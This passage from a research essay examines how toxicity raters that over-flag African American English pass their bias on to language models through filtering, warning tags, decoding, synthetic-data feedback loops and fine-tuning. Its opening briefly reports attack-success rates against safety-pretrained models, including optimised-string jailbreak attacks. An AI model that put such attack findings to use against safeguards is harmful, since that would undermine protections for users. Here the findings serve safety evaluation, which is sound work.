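Warning tags and the search that avoids them reduced attack success from 20.0% to 8.4%. Most of the total improvement came from rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. Removing unsafe text alone made the model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests, perhaps because it had never learned to tell them from harmless ones.

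A separate model judged whether each attack had succeeded, so this result isn't circular like those of the toxicity experiments. The check for false alarms was less independent because it used GPT-4o-mini, whose judgments had also helped train the rater. Maini and colleagues gave the models 300 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and GPT-4o-mini decided whether each reply was a refusal. They found no obvious increase in refusals, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest one.

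None of these tests compares dialects or social groups. An increase in refusals across all kinds of requests would probably show up in a set of 300, but an increase limited to requests in African American English (AAE) would not unless the set contained enough of them.

Unlike labels alone, the rewriting could also remove dialect from the texts. When the rater wrongly flags a harmless text, a language model rewrites it with warnings and explanations, probably in standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that language models tend to make the dialect more standard. In their small-model experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had Llama rewrite toxic sentences while keeping their meaning. This reduced the trained model's bias much less than deleting the sentences did, and they suspect that the rewritten text introduced Llama's own style and biases.

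Sam and colleagues used the same measures but started them at different points in a training run of 600 billion tokens: at the beginning, after 20%, after 60%, or never. Until then, the model trained only on text that the rater had scored as safe. The best time depended on how the model chose its words:

- With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% usually gave the safest models. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe.
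- With Safe Beam Search, starting at the beginning worked best. This was true of the base model, after instruction training, and after fine-tuning on mathematics.
- Against attacks that add an optimised string of characters to a request, models using Safe Beam Search resisted best if the measures had started after 20% or 60%.

General ability hardly declined. Average accuracy on seven standard tests was 37.2% with the earliest start and 36.1% with safe text only. An earlier start also gave the model more rewritten text and refusals, so the comparison of start times doesn't isolate the effect of timing. But more of this material did not consistently make models safer, so timing probably matters too.

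Sam and colleagues didn't examine any social group either. They think Safe Beam Search benefits when tagging starts early because the model has longer to learn which text the tag goes with. If the rater over-flags a dialect, the model would also have longer to learn the false association between that dialect and the tag.

Associations learned in pretraining may also be harder to remove. When Maini and colleagues added the tags only during fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time after the mathematics training, compared with about 8% when the tags had been there from the start. Korbak and colleagues likewise got lower toxicity scores by labelling all of the training text than by labelling only the last half or the last tenth. Both groups count this durability as an advantage, which it is when the labels are correct, but it could also make the rater's mistakes harder to correct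 later.

### The nearest evidence on dialect

Labels can mark quality as well as harm. *Introspective X Training* (2026) compares training on every quality tier, with labels, against training on only the best tiers. Models trained on the top tier alone began to get worse once training exceeded about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, apparently because the same documents had been repeated too many times. Training on all the tiers with labels avoided this, which is a good reason to keep low-scoring text, including any AAE the quality rater had marked down. But the comparison uses benchmark scores, which don't show what a model learns about a dialect that mostly appears with a low-quality label.

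No published study appears to have measured a dialect or identity gap in a model pretrained on labelled text. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues' study of GeDi, which steers a finished model with a smaller one trained on labelled comments. GeDi sharply widened the gap between GPT-2's perplexity on harmless AAE tweets and on white-aligned ones.

Steering by learned labels can push a model away from a dialect, even when the text is harmless. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to control tokens, because GeDi has a setting that amplifies the smaller model's influence on GPT-2's output and control tokens have no equivalent. GeDi's labels also came from people who had judged forum comments, and GPT-2 had never trained on those labels.

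### The missing experiment

A direct test would train the same model on five versions of one corpus:

1. all the text, without labels;
2. the text with flagged sentences removed and other unflagged text added to replace them;
3. all the text, with flagged sentences labelled "bad" and the rest "good";
4. the same as the third, except that people have corrected the labels on harmless AAE sentences;
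5. the same as the third, except that people have corrected an equal number of wrong labels on harmless sentences in standard English.

The filtered and labelled versions should use the same rater, the same threshold and text segments of the same length. Neither Korbak and colleagues nor Prabhumoye and colleagues matched all of these, so neither experiment isolates the effect of labelling. The fourth version would show how much harm the false positives on AAE do. The fifth would show whether correcting label errors of any kind helps just as much. Trhlik and colleagues used a similar control when they removed as many non-toxic sentences as toxic ones.

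The corpus would need more AAE than most corpora contain. At the shares that Deas and colleagues found in large web corpora other than FineWeb-Edu, a corpus the size of the one Korbak and colleagues used would include between 140 and 3,500 documents labelled as AAE, many of them wrongly. The researchers could add text of known origin. One public collection of interviews with African American speakers contained about 64,500 sentences when Resende and colleagues used it, enough to split between training and testing. Interviews don't have the spellings that people use online, so the added text should also include writing by AAE speakers.

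For the main test, the researchers would need pairs of harmless texts with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in standard English. They would then calculate

(rise in loss on AAE) − (rise in loss on standard English)

where each rise is relative to the model trained without labels. They should do this with "good" in front of the text, with "bad", and with no label. If the gap appeared only with "good", the model would have learned the dialect but would avoid it when steered. A gap without any label would mean that labelling had damaged its general knowledge of AAE too.

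The back-translation that Kim and colleagues used is a helpful check on such pairs. They compared each back-translated prompt with the original, using two toxicity classifiers and a measure of meaning. The classifiers saw only standard English, so their errors on dialect couldn't affect the check. Back-translation doesn't show whether the AAE is natural, which native speakers would need to judge. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three native speakers checked 2,000 examples in random order, and later compared pairs of continuations without knowing which system had written each one.

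Loss alone wouldn't be enough, so I would add three tests:

- After a harmless passage, how likely does the model consider the "bad" label for the next sentence? Comparing the answer for AAE and standard English with the rater's own error rates would show whether the model had inherited the disparity or enlarged it.
- When steered with "good" and given an opening in AAE, does the model continue in the dialect, and do people find the result relevant and harmless? These people should include AAE speakers.
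- Does the model judge speakers by their dialect? *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes work by Hofmann and colleagues in which models made negative judgments about speakers of AAE even though their explicit statements about African Americans were comparatively positive.

Researchers would need more human ratings than earlier work used. If 2% of continuations were toxic after standard English and 4% after AAE, they would need about 1,140 ratings for each dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Welbl and colleagues had 100 for each combination of model and dialect. A parallel test for identity terms would take less work, since template sentences like those of Dixon and colleagues are easy to produce in large numbers.

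A first attempt would not need much computing. Trhlik and colleagues needed about 30 GPU-hours to train one of their small models. At that rate, training five versions five times each, to separate real effects from chance, would take about 750 GPU-hours. Penedo and colleagues used eight times as many just to run the classifier that selected FineWeb-Edu. Korbak and colleagues have published their code and datasets, so much of the preparation is already done. Human labelling would probably cost more than the training. A model that small may learn too little AAE for the result to apply to larger ones, so at least the first three versions would be worth repeating with a billion parameters or more.

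## Why consistent errors do more damage than random ones

If a rater's mistakes are random, there is good evidence that they cancel out when a model sees enough labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled picture they added 100 with random labels, and their best network still identified 91% of new digits. Because the random labels fall evenly on all ten digits, about 11 of every 101 labels are right and about 10 go to each wrong digit. With enough pictures, a network can detect that small surplus. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a general version of this result. With two possible labels and unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the chance of a random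 flip is below one half.

Similar results exist for pretraining. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (Ru, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained models the size of GPT-2 on web text mixed with random tokens. Adding 5% random tokens raised the loss on clean text by only 0.2%, and 20% raised it by about 1%. But the text had no labels, so the experiment didn't test the effect of wrong ones. The paper's explanation also assumes that gibberish never resembles real text, so a model can learn the two separately. That explanation doesn't cover a harmless dialect sentence labelled "bad", because the sentence is real text.

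The digit experiment has a similar limit. Its wrong labels could depend on which digit the picture showed, "but not on the image itself", whereas a rater's errors depend on the text.

### Random flips keep the ranking

Let p be the true chance that a text with certain features is harmful. Suppose a rater is always right, except that it flips each label at random with probability r. A text can then get the label "bad" in two ways. It is harmful and the label stays as it is, which has probability p(1 − r), or it is harmless and the label flips, which has probability (1 − p)r. Together these give

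r + (1 − 2r)p

Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, use this formula, which they credit to earlier work. If r is 0.2, a text with no chance of being harmful gets the label "bad" 20% of the time, one with a 10% chance gets it 26% of the time, and one with a 90% chance gets it 74% of the time. These rates are closer together than the original chances but stay in the same order, because 1 − 2r is positive whenever r is below one half. When r is one half, every text gets the label "bad" half the time, so the labels contain no information.

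Random flips still make learning harder. At r = 0.4, the difference between any two texts shrinks to a fifth of its true size, so a model needs at least 25 times as many examples to detect it equally reliably. The model also has to be flexible, because Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a proof that, in specially constructed cases, even a little random noise can reduce a simple linear classifier to guessing. Large language models are flexible and have plenty of data, so the developer's argument is sound for random errors.

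### Errors that follow a group

Now suppose the rater catches all harmful text but also flags harmless text from group g at a rate of f_g. The chance that a text from that group gets the label "bad" is

p + (1 − p)f_g

This is a special case of a formula in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016), which allows the error rate to differ for every text. The table compares random flips with the errors of a rater that wrongly flags 20% of harmless sentences in a dialect and 5% of other harmless sentences. These rates come from the earlier invented example.

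| True chance of harm | Labelled "bad": random flips, any text | Labelled "bad": consistent errors, dialect | Labelled "bad": consistent errors, other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 10% | 26% | 28% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 74% | 92% | 90.5% |

Consistent errors change how sentences rank by apparent harm. A harmless dialect sentence gets the label "bad" 20% of the time, more often than a standard English sentence with a 10% chance of being harmful. The standard English sentence would need a 16% chance of being harmful to get the label as often. A model that predicts these labels well therefore has to treat the dialect as evidence of harm.

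The total number of wrong labels is a poor measure of the damage they do. In a set of 1,000,000 harmless sentences, 1% of which are in the dialect, flipping labels at random 20% of the time produces about 200,000 errors, while the consistent rater produces 51,500. Yet the model learns a difference between the groups only from the consistent rater's labels.

More data makes the damage from consistent errors worse. The next table shows the difference a model would find between the two groups' "bad" rates in harmless text, plus or minus one standard error.

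| Harmless sentences from each group | Random flips | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 ± 5.7 points | 15 ± 4.6 points |
| 10,000 | 0 ± 0.6 points | 15 ± 0.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0 ± 0.06 points | 15 ± 0.05 points |

Random flips may create a difference by chance in a small sample, but it disappears in a larger one. If the errors are consistent, the difference stays at 15 points as the sample grows, and the model has more evidence for it.

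The formula also treats errors as random within the group, but a real rater gives the same text the same score every time. If the rater always flags a harmless sentence, f is 1 for that sentence, and the formula gives a 100% chance of "bad" whatever p is. The label then contains no information about harm, and more labels from the same rater can't correct it. The proofs by Menon and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every text's label contains some information.

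Some errors that depend on the text are less harmful. Menon and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the ranking is preserved if mistakes are most common on texts that are hard to judge. They also prove that a decision at the 50% mark stays correct if each text's label is equally likely to flip in either direction and the chance of a flip is below one half. Over-flagging a dialect fits neither case, because the rater flags plainly harmless sentences and the errors go in one direction.

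### Experiments that compare the two kinds of error

Feature-dependent label noise means labelling errors that depend on the content of the example. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) compares several kinds of error on small pictures of clothing, with 35% of the training labels wrong in each case. For the feature-dependent errors, the researchers used a trained network to find pictures that resembled another category, then gave them that category's label. In a third version, they placed the errors in clusters of similar pictures. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures.

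| Share of training data used | Random errors | Errors in clusters | Errors on look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 74% | 77% |
| 40% | 88% | 81% | 75% |
| 100% | 89% | 83% | 76% |

When errors were random, ten times as much data raised accuracy by seven points. The extra data didn't help when the errors were on look-alikes. It helped when errors were clustered, but accuracy stopped at 83%.

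The damage was also hard to notice. On held-out pictures whose labels had the same kind of errors as the training labels, the network trained on look-alike errors scored 83% and the one trained on random errors scored 58%. On correct labels, the network trained on random errors scored higher. Using Detoxify to check a model trained on Detoxify's labels has the same weakness. Similarly, *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) shows that if label errors differ between groups, forcing a classifier to treat the groups equally according to those labels can make it both less accurate and less fair.

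How the error rate varies seems to matter most. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022), errors that depended on the input were no more harmful than errors that depended only on the category, as long as the chance of an error was the same for every input. This fits the formulas, where the ranking changes because f differs between groups.

*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) tested how well BERT, an early language model, could learn to sort news by topic from faulty labels. Randomly mislabeling 70% of an English dataset lowered accuracy by only about 10%. In a Hausa dataset labeled by simple rules, about half the labels were wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 35%. One rule for the topic "Africa" looked for the names of African countries and capitals, much as a toxicity word list looks for rude words.

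The two datasets also differed in language and size (108,000 English training examples and 2,045 Hausa ones), so the type of error may explain only part of the gap. BERT's behaviour during training is better evidence that the type of error matters. With random errors, its loss was clearly higher on wrongly labelled examples than on correctly labelled ones. With errors produced by rules, the two groups were much harder to tell apart by their loss, and BERT learned right and wrong labels at similar rates.

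The experiment that best separates the two kinds of error comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which studies what happens when a weaker model labels the training data for a stronger one. The researchers represented science questions by numerical features from a model in the GPT-4 family. The weak classifier, or teacher, used only some of the features. The strong one, the student, used more, so it could copy the teacher exactly. They trained students on three sets of labels:

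- With the teacher's own labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the teacher, and it copied many of the teacher's mistakes.
- With the same number of mistakes placed at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
- With the labels of one teacher plus random flips, the student recovered roughly that teacher's accuracy. It had averaged out the random flips but not the teacher's own mistakes.

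A rater's output probably resembles the third set. A large model may remove the errors that are close to random, but the errors on a dialect would remain.

In another test, Burns and colleagues kept the number of wrong labels fixed but put them all on the longest questions. Models learned these errors much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. Dialect spelling may be a similarly easy feature to learn.

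In the main experiments, where ordinary small models produced the labels, the strongest students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than weaker students did. Those students had finished pretraining before they saw any labels, so their prior knowledge may have helped them avoid some of the errors. A model that sees the labels from the start of pretraining has less prior knowledge to draw on.

### Can a weak classifier make a good filter?

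Filtering is different because the trained model never sees the labels. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford studied label errors in filtering meant to produce a model that knew little about medicine but was otherwise normal. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. To simulate worse classifiers, they flipped a share of its decisions at random and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text.

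Random flips made filtering substantially worse, and the first small increases in error did the most damage. This is consistent with the formulas, which describe a model that learns to predict labels. In a filtered corpus, every medical passage that the classifier misses can teach the model some medicine, and correct deletions elsewhere don't undo that. Random false positives distort the corpus less, because they remove the same share of every kind of harmless text.

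Rathi and Radford nevertheless argue that a bad classifier can become a good filter in two steps:

1. Lower the threshold until the classifier catches nearly all of the medical text, and accept many more false positives.
2. Train a larger model on what remains.

Even a poor classifier should remove a larger share of medical text than of other text. A large enough model can then learn everything else from the text that is left. In the paper's test, stricter filters brought models closer to the goal as the models grew. But the test used the best classifier with lower thresholds rather than the artificially worsened classifiers, so the claim about bad classifiers is partly an extrapolation.

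The method removes more harmless text, and the stricter filters made the models worse at non-medical text too. The damage is also likely to be uneven. With the ordinary threshold, the largest models became slightly worse at biology, which resembles medicine, but not at other subjects. For a toxicity filter, the equivalent of biology is harmless text that the rater scores as nearly toxic, such as writing in AAE, reclaimed slurs, or a discussion of being gay.

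Suppose that lowering the threshold makes the filter remove 30% of harmless ordinary sentences instead of 5%, and 60% of harmless dialect sentences instead of 20%.

| | Ordinary harmless sentences | Harmless dialect sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 990,000 | 10,000 |
| After the original filter | 940,500 | 8,000 |
| After the stricter filter | 693,000 | 4,000 |

Plenty of ordinary English remains in the training data, but the filter has removed more than half of the dialect text, and the 4,000 sentences left are probably those with the fewest distinctive spellings. Training a larger model compensates for lost text only if enough similar text remains, which is less likely for a dialect that was already rare. Much of the damage from making the filter catch more harmful text would therefore fall on speakers of the dialect.

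Rathi and Radford's experiments don't test this prediction. They filtered medical text, flipped labels at random in the runs on label errors, and did not compare social groups. A direct test could train two models with the same number of flipped labels, one with all the flips in a single kind of harmless text and the other with the flips spread evenly, and then compare them.

### Learning from a biased teacher

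Rathi and Radford examined consistent errors in a separate experiment on training the classifier itself. They had a small classifier label new examples, then trained a larger one on those labels. The larger classifier was more accurate than the smaller one at judging single tokens, but consistently worse at judging whole documents. Many pretraining filters judge whole documents, so a larger classifier trained on a smaller one's labels may not correct the smaller one's mistakes. The experiment measured only overall accuracy on medical text, so errors on a small group could have persisted even where token-level accuracy improved.

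In the mathematical model of Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, a weak teacher learns from data with one share of minority-group examples, then labels data that may have a different share. If the shares are equal, a strong student with enough of the teacher's labels always outperforms the teacher. If they differ, the student may fail to outperform it even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows.

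Toxicity raters often face such a mismatch. AAE was over-represented in one of the main sets of labelled tweets but is very rare in web corpora. Liu and colleagues confirmed the pattern in experiments, many on pictures with misleading backgrounds. Their result is a reason to doubt that a stronger model will correct a biased rater. But because they fine-tuned models that had already been pretrained, it doesn't show how large the remaining error would be in a language model pretrained on the rater's judgments.

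## When the model's bias exceeds the rater's

If a model doesn't correct its rater's errors, it may repeat them or make them larger. It's hard to tell which happened, because researchers usually measure a rater's disparity in false positive rates and a model's in loss, in what it writes or in how it judges people. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering training data with Perspective raised loss more on tweets in African American English than on white-aligned ones. But no formula converts a loss gap into a difference in error rates, so we can't tell from their result whether the model's disparity was larger than Perspective's.

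A dialect's share of the text can measure both the rater's bias and the model's. In the invented corpus from earlier, a dialect makes up 1% of the harmless text but only 0.84% of the text that passes the rater. If a model trained on that text, or steered towards it, also writes the dialect 0.84% of the time, it has inherited the rater's disparity. At 0.5% it would have amplified the disparity, and at 0.95% it would have corrected part of it.

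### How a cutoff enlarges a small difference

Some of the growth in bias happens before any model is trained. Suppose a rater's scores on harmless text follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the average for a dialect is 0.3 standard deviations higher than for other text. The two distributions overlap heavily, so a randomly chosen dialect sentence outscores a randomly chosen sentence from other text only 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The table shows how different cutoffs affect a dialect that starts at 1% of the corpus.

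| Cutoff, set on the other text | Other text flagged | Dialect flagged | Ratio of flag rates | Dialect share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the top 5% | 5% | 8.9% | 1.8 | 0.96% |
| Flag the top 15.9% | 15.9% | 24.2% | 1.5 | 0.90% |
| Keep the lowest 22% | 78% | 86% | 1.1 | 0.65% |
| Keep the lowest 9% | 91% | 95% | 1.04 | 0.56% |

When the cutoff is far from the average, a small shift greatly changes the proportion of sentences beyond it. In the third row, the filter keeps 22% of the other text but only 14% of the dialect. Cutoffs this strict are realistic. The strictest filter that Welbl and colleagues tested kept 22% of C4's documents, and the educational filter behind FineWeb-Edu kept about 9% of FineWeb's tokens.

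The last two columns suggest opposite conclusions about fairness. The strictest filter leaves the dialect with the smallest share of the training text, yet it looks the fairest by flag rate because it flags nearly everything from both groups. Flag rates show who bears the errors of a lenient filter, but the rates at which text survives are more informative for a strict one.

Real toxicity scores are skewed, not bell-shaped. In Ghimire's test, half of the AAE tweets scored below about 0.05, and a high-scoring minority raised the average. If such a minority caused the whole difference between two groups, even a lenient filter would remove most of those texts, and a stricter one would widen the gap much less than in the table.

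The disparity in the corpus can be calculated exactly from the score distributions and the cutoff, but whether it counts as amplification depends on the comparison. It is larger than the difference in average scores suggests, yet it equals the disparity in the rater's decisions at that cutoff, so a model that learns the remaining text perfectly only inherits it. A developer who finds a small gap in average scores and then applies a strict cutoff will underestimate the effect.

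### Decoding that favours likely text

Steering with a control token reproduces the rater's disparity only if the model picks each word at random according to its probabilities. Developers often use decoding methods that favour likely words, because plain sampling occasionally picks a very unlikely one. One method sets a temperature T, which raises the odds between any two words to the power 1/T, so values below 1 favour the likelier word. Another, nucleus sampling, samples only from the likeliest words that together reach some total probability, often 90%.

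In the earlier example, a model continued "He" with "is" 90% of the time and with the AAE form "be" 10% of the time. Steering with "good" lowered the rate of "be" to 8.6%. If those are the only two options, the decoding method matters much more than the steering.

| Decoding method | Chance of "be" without steering | Chance of "be" with "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 10% | 8.6% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% |
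| Temperature 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Nucleus sampling at 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Always the likeliest word | 0% | 0% |

Most of the fall would happen to any uncommon form, even with an unbiased rater. But the rater's effect also grows as the temperature drops. Steering reduces the chance of "be" by 14% under plain sampling, 21% at a temperature of 0.7 and 29% at 0.5.

The effect can also reverse. After several sentences of AAE, a good model should give "be" a probability much higher than 10%, and decoding that favours likely words may then keep the output in the dialect. The shrinkage should therefore be strongest when the prompt contains no AAE.

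Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, illustrate the general problem with photographs of healthcare workers who could be either doctors or nurses. If two thirds of the training pictures are labeled "nurse" and nothing in them distinguishes the two, a model that always picks the likelier label will call everyone a nurse, while a model that samples its labels will keep the proportion at two thirds.

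Their experiments show the same pattern. For one set of everyday activities, about 70% of the training pictures were labelled as showing women, but the trained model gave that label to 90%. This is amplification in a single step, measured against the training data. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 to complete sentences from the web, then repeatedly retrained it on a mixture of human text and its own completions. Detoxify classified 23% of the original text and 14.5% of the first model's completions as toxic. After 13 rounds, the figure for completions was still 14.5% with nucleus sampling but had fallen to 11.5% with beam search, which looks for the most probable text.

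The fall in toxicity is welcome, but it suggests that searching for probable text can make an uncommon kind of writing even rarer. The evidence for this effect is good for gender labels on pictures and reasonable for some features of text. Taori and Hashimoto did not measure dialect, so the effect on AAE is still an inference.

### When filtered output becomes the next corpus

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, which gives a rater's errors a chance to build up. Suppose a developer has a model write the next corpus, filters it, trains a new model on what passes, and repeats the process. If each filter wrongly flags 20% of the dialect sentences and 5% of the others, then

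odds of dialect after n rounds = odds at the start × (0.80 / 0.95)ⁿ

A dialect that starts at 1% falls to 0.84% after one round, 0.43% after five and 0.18% after ten. Each round only passes on the rater's disparity, but the final model's disparity is much larger than the rater's.

This example assumes that each round produces new errors at the same rate, which is less likely than it sounds. A rater that always gives a sentence the same score, used with the same threshold, can remove that sentence only once. A perfect model would then write only sentences that had already passed, so the next filter would remove nothing and the dialect would stay at 0.84%. The decline could continue if the model kept writing new sentences that resemble the flagged ones, or if the developer switched to a different rater. It would also continue if each round removed a fixed share of the text, such as the highest-scoring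 5%, because some text always has the highest scores.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse selection of that relative kind. In their mathematical model, someone generates K candidates and keeps one, with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is the score that the selector gives to candidate x. The next model learns only from the candidates kept. When K is very large, the probability of x changes each round according to

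pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r under pₜ)

If e^r is 0.80 for every dialect sentence and 0.95 for every other sentence, this gives exactly the decline in the invented example. With only two candidates to choose from, the dialect's share would fall by about 9% in the first round instead of 16%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r keeps rising until only text with the highest score remains. A dialect that always scored even slightly lower would therefore eventually disappear. They also show that training repeatedly on selected text has the same effect as optimising directly for the selector's preferences, even though the model is never given a score. The process therefore also optimises for any bias in those preferences.

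Their strongest result assumes perfect learning and no new human text. Adding original data in every round limits how far the model drifts from where it started. In the invented example, if half of each new corpus is human text with 1% dialect, and the filter is applied to the whole corpus, the dialect's share levels off at about 0.73%. If only a tenth is human text, it levels off at about 0.35%.

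Taori and Hashimoto prove a similar limit for models that label or write new data without a filter. If each round adds m human examples and k from the model, and one round of training changes the bias by at most δ, the total change can never exceed

(m + k) / m × δ

With equal amounts of human and model data, the limit is twice the change from one round, and with 80% model data it is five times. In a test on pictures, half of which showed dogs, 90 rounds increased the share labelled "dog" by only 0.8% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3% when it supplied half. The limit is less reliable when a model searches for likely text. With beam search, the average number of quotation marks in GPT-2's completions rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the predicted limit.

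### Experiments on training with synthetic text

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, warn that when earlier models' outputs enter later training sets, the new models can lose accuracy, fairness and representation of minority groups. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, looked for such a loop in language models. They took a model with 0.5 billion parameters and trained it on 27,752 biographies of people in 28 occupations. They then had the model write new biographies, trained it on them, and repeated this five times.

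After each round, the model read a real biography and had to choose between two occupations for the person. For each occupation, the researchers calculated the difference between how often it chose correctly for men and for women, then combined the 28 differences into one number (their root mean square, in percentage points). In one version of the experiment, the model continued the first 30 tokens of human biographies, and in another it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples.

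| Further rounds of training | Human text only | Model's continuations | Model's whole biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 12.4 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | – | 19.4 | 13.5 |

Training on the model's continuations widened the gap, and the comparison with human text shows that repeated training alone did not. For nurses, the model's advantage in recognising women grew from 9 points to 43 when it trained on continuations. When it trained on whole human-written biographies, the gap widened at first but had almost returned to its original size by the fifth round. Some of the movement is probably noise, since the difference among people who worked as models went from 7 points in favour of men to 21 in favour of women and then to 24 in favour of men.

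Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias increases before ordinary measures show damage. That seems right after one round, when the gap had grown and general knowledge had barely changed. Their other evidence, that the model's perplexity kept improving, is weaker because they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and a model can usually predict its own writing easily.

This is evidence that training on synthetic text can amplify an association between gender and occupation, but the experiment had no rater and did not involve dialect. Ferbach and colleagues provide a theory of repeated selection, and Proskurina and colleagues tested repeated training without selection. A test that combined a biased toxicity rater with several generations of language models would show whether the effect in the dialect example actually occurs.

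### When the model becomes the next rater

Language models already produce many of the labels that small raters learn from, so a model trained on filtered text may help filter the next corpus. In the June 2026 audit, three guardrails, which are themselves language models, disproportionately flagged some of the same groups that the C4 word list did. This doesn't show that any of them learned the pattern from filtered text.

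Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, come closer to showing how a corpus can change a rater. They collected text from left- or right-leaning news outlets or Reddit forums and used a classifier to remove hateful content. They then continued the pretraining of RoBERTa, an early language model, separately on each collection. Finally, they fine-tuned each version on the same labelled examples of hate speech, so that only the extra pretraining text differed.

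The extra text changed the models' political answers. On a scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's score on social questions from 2.97 to −3.03, although most shifts were much smaller. The table gives the resulting detectors' scores, out of 100, for recognising hate speech against four groups.

| Extra pretraining text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | White people | Men |
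|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.6 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 86.2 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Both left-leaning versions were better at detecting hatred of Black and LGBTQ+ people, while both right-leaning versions were slightly better at detecting hatred of white people. The differences are mostly one or two points, and the pattern does not hold for men, where right-leaning Reddit text gave the worst result. These differences barely show in overall accuracy on the same task, which ranged only from 88.3% to 88.8%.

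Feng and colleagues show that ordinary, non-hateful text can influence a detector even after fine-tuning on identical labels. But they chose the text by its political leaning rather than by a rater's scores, and they did not test AAE. They also show only that a disparity can pass from a corpus to a rater, not that it is amplified.

Whether this enlarges the original disparity depends on how much the new rater's mistakes overlap with the original rater's. Suppose the original rater wrongly flags 20% of the dialect and 5% of the rest, and a new rater with the same error rates checks what passed. If it makes the same mistakes, it removes nothing more. If its mistakes are unrelated to the original rater's, the two together remove 36% of the dialect and 9.75% of the rest, and the dialect's share falls to 0.71%. A model would therefore do further damage here if it had learned a vaguer bias against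 the whole dialect, but not if it had copied its rater perfectly.

### What fine-tuning changes

A developer might expect later training to make bias from pretraining irrelevant. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested how much of a fine-tuned classifier's bias comes from pretraining in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They used RoBERTa for two tasks, identifying people's occupations from online biographies and detecting toxic comments in the Wikipedia data that Dixon and colleagues had studied. Before fine-tuning, they added random noise to the model, applied a bias-reduction method, or replaced the pretrained weights with random values.

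For occupations, these changes made little difference. Across the 28 occupations, the biases of classifiers without pretraining correlated at 0.93 with those of the ordinary model. After strong bias reduction, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". For toxicity, the correlation was lower, at 0.64. Removing pretraining modestly reduced the typical bias but not the largest biases, such as the one against "gay".

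A statistical comparison of the toxicity classifiers also suggested that the fine-tuning data affected their bias more than the pretrained model did. When the proportion of an identity term's mentions in that data that were toxic rose by 10%, the false positive rate for the term rose by 6.3%. A large increase of about one standard deviation in the pretrained model's negative associations with the term raised the false positive rate by only 3.7%.

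The result changed when Steed and colleagues deleted every mention of the identity terms from the fine-tuning comments. A classifier without pretraining lost its earlier bias pattern, but the pretrained one kept it almost intact (correlation 0.93) and still classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Pretraining apparently supplied the association when fine-tuning offered no examples. It could similarly supply associations with AAE when the fine-tuning data contains little of it, though the researchers caution that their findings may not extend to dialect or to tasks other than classification.

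This suggests that fine-tuning can hide a rater's errors, replace them or add new ones, depending on the examples it uses. A developer who fine-tuned a model on the old tweet datasets, which label many harmless AAE tweets "offensive", could recreate the bias even if the pretraining corpus had been fair.

### Prejudice against AAE in finished models

Chatbots have usually had much more varied training after pretraining than these classifiers, but they have still shown prejudice against AAE. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 models texts in AAE or standard English, without mentioning race, and asked what the writer was like. Some of the texts were pairs with the same meaning, one in each dialect. Three early models, GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, associated AAE most strongly with adjectives that included "ignorant",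 "lazy" and "stupid".

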